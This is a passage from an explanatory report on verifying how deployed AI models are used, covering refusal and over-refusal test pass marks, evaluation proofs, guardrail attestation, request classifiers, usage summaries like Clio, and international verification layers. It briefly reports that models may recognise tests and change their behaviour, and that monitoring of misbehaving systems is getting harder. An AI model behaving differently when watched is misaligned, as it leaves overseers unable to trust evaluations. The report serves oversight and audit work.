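| Kind of request | Example | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared use | Summarize this application in 100 words | Correct and complete in 97% of cases |
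| Excluded use | Rank these 40 applicants by likelihood of fraud | Declines 99% |
| Similar but permitted | List the documents missing from this application | Answers 98% |

The third row guards against a model that refuses too much. Setting pass marks for refusing too much and for refusing too little also avoids the vagueness of the Pentagon's disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates".

Checking such percentages takes many tests. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) divides the work between the supplier and an auditor. Number the possible tests r, let a fixed program G turn each number into a request, and let M be the model. A rule φ gives 1 if the answer meets the standard and 0 if it doesn't. The result of test r is then

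z(r) = φ(G(r), M(G(r))),

and the supplier's public claim concerns the average of z over all r. To support the claim, the supplier runs a number of tests proportional to 1/g², where g is the gap between a true and a false claim that the audit should be able to detect. For a gap of one percentage point, that means on the order of 10,000 tests. The auditor can regenerate any request from its number, so the protocol lets the auditor confirm the claim by checking far fewer. This is a real saving when a person has to grade each answer.

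Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of a general model's purpose. A plate reader that passes its tests is probably meant for reading plates, because it can do almost nothing else. The city's assistant would pass the summarizing test, but it would also pass tests for translating, writing code and drafting a press release. Nobody can test for everything it should not do. A refusal is also weaker evidence than inability, because a model that declines to rank applicants still has the skills to do it, and further training can remove the refusal.

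A filter outside the model can add some protection if it is switched on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a method that uses protected hardware to sign a record that a named filter processed a particular response. The user can check the record without seeing the rest of the system. The record shows that the filter ran, but the filter may still miss things.

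Recent models may also recognize that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns in its trends report that this awareness may lead models to change their behavior and make the results unreliable. An office assistant asked to summarize applications has less reason to behave differently, but a refusal test may be easy to recognize. The city could make its tests more realistic by using old case files with the names changed. But monitoring after delivery may not make up for weak tests. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests of models, reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

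### Are staff using it as declared?

A classifier, often a smaller model, can check each request as it arrives to see whether it belongs to a listed category. If it does, the supplier blocks it, records it or alerts somebody. The classifier's result is better evidence than the reason an officer types into a search form, because it is based on the request itself.

All four suppliers in Ansari's comparison run filters of this kind, but customers' control over them varies. Amazon sells a filter that customers can configure, while Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers and can suspend an account. The standard categories mostly cover harmful content; Google's configurable ones, for example, are hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material. A polite request to rank benefit applicants fits none of them, so the city would have to write its own category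 to catch it.

It would also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose staff make 1 million requests a year and 100 of them ask for a forbidden ranking. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would produce

- 95 correct alarms, and
- 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000 false ones.

Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. The alarms would still be useful, since an auditor can read 5,000 requests but not a million. But a city that treated every alarm as misconduct would accuse many innocent caseworkers.

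Classifiers work best when the forbidden use is visible in the words and do badly when the same words can serve two purposes. A request to summarize a person's travel over the past month could come from a fraud investigator or from a caseworker helping someone claim expenses, and the text alone doesn't show which.

Usually only the supplier and the customer see monitoring alarms, and the supplier may not keep much to check later. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content left out of them or choose no retention. A benefits office with confidential files has a good reason to ask for that.

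#### Summaries of use

Anthropic's Clio system (*Clio*, 2024) reports what people use a chatbot for without having staff read millions of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes the steps in this process.

1. A model notes what each user asked for and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar notes into clusters.
3. A model summarizes each cluster, and the system drops clusters with too few chats or users, for example under 50 chats.
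4. Another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

The 2024 study covered the free and individual paid versions of Claude, so it does not describe government use. Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work tasks people give Claude. In 2025, OpenAI researchers published a similar study of ChatGPT that used automated classifiers.

A city could publish such a summary of its own assistant every year. If the summary showed that 4% of requests compared applicants with one another, residents would know that the declared purpose was out of date. But the rule that protects privacy also hides rare uses, so the system would probably drop a cluster of 20 ranking requests from one investigator. *CLIOPATRA* also showed that private information can still be extracted from Clio's output. That is a serious concern for a benefits office, where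 a detail about a rare illness might identify someone.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a way to disclose single incidents when the model runs where the provider cannot read the conversation. A log gives the provider and the user identical copies of any report about the conversation, along with the reason for disclosing it. In the test, the model removed the user's secret from the report. A city auditor could take the provider's place, but would be relying on a model to decide what to leave out.

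#### What cloud providers can infer

A cloud provider can often distinguish a large training run from a model answering requests without reading its customers' data, because it knows how many chips they rent, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that verifying workloads in detail is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data".

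Ansari describes a finer method for models made up of many specialized parts, called experts, only a few of which are active for each request. A record of which experts were active could distinguish coding from recalling facts. Every such model already generates this information internally, but none of the four suppliers gives it to customers or regulators. The record would also not show the purpose of a request, since summarizing an application to help someone and summarizing it to build a fraud case would probably activate much the same experts.

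### Classified and disconnected networks

Suppliers lose most of this evidence when a government runs the model on its own network. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company has told a court that it has no visibility into the models the Pentagon has deployed and no "kill switch" for them.

OpenAI runs its own classifiers in the cloud, which is the most direct technical check on declared use that any supplier has announced for a classified network. How much this check can do depends on details that are not public, such as whether the classifiers see every request, who reviews the alarms and whether the Pentagon can overrule them. OpenAI's stated remedy for a violation is to terminate the contract, but the cleared staff who found the violation probably could not publish the evidence.

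Ansari rated 20 technical methods against different adversaries, from ordinary users to states with great technical resources. None was adequate against such a state when it runs the model itself. Most of the methods depend on the model's operator being willing to cooperate, or at least unable to control the evidence.

Attestation could still help inspectors who work for the same government. An inspector general with a security clearance could check the signed reports inside the network, because confirming a signature does not require contacting the supplier. The Pentagon could also publish the fingerprint of each language model it had approved without exposing secret prompts, and outside evaluators could then check whether they had tested that model. The Pentagon might reasonably object that the list would tell adversaries which models to study, though it has already announced most of its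 suppliers.

### Verifying international agreements

Checking a deployed model is hardest between states that distrust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of checks on large-scale AI development and use, so that an agreement would not depend on any single layer.

| Group | Examples | What inspectors would learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features of the AI chips | Signed certificates describing a workload | What the chips ran, if the chips are trustworthy |
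| Separate devices | Taps on network cables, power sensors | Whether the activity fits the declaration |
| People | Whistleblower programs | What employees know or suspect |

Network taps would let inspectors check afterwards whether a state ran the model and code it declared. A tap records the data that passes between machines. Inspectors then select part of the work, run it again on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. This requires engineers to make a model give exactly the same output twice, which is difficult because different chips round numbers differently. Xia and colleagues report that a plan for verifying the training of advanced models also relies on such taps, and that building ones fast enough remains an open problem.

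The case for using several layers is partly arithmetic. If each of six layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and the misses were independent, all six would miss it only

0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%

of the time. In practice the misses would not be fully independent, because a state that controls the building, the chips and the staff might defeat several layers at once. Nobody has tested the whole scheme.

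The proposal would also be of limited use for checking what a government AI system is for. It concerns rules about models, data, code and large-scale computing, and is aimed at facilities with thousands of advanced chips, but a police force can run a capable model on one server. Inspectors could confirm that a data center ran only evaluated models and still not know whether an officer was using one to plan a flood evacuation or a raid.

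The whistleblower layer is the easiest to adopt domestically, since it needs no new hardware and can cover a small office as well as a data center. Leaked emails have already exposed one government AI tool, Mobile Fortify. A legislature could make such disclosures less risky by letting staff report undeclared uses to a cleared inspector and protecting the jobs of those who do.
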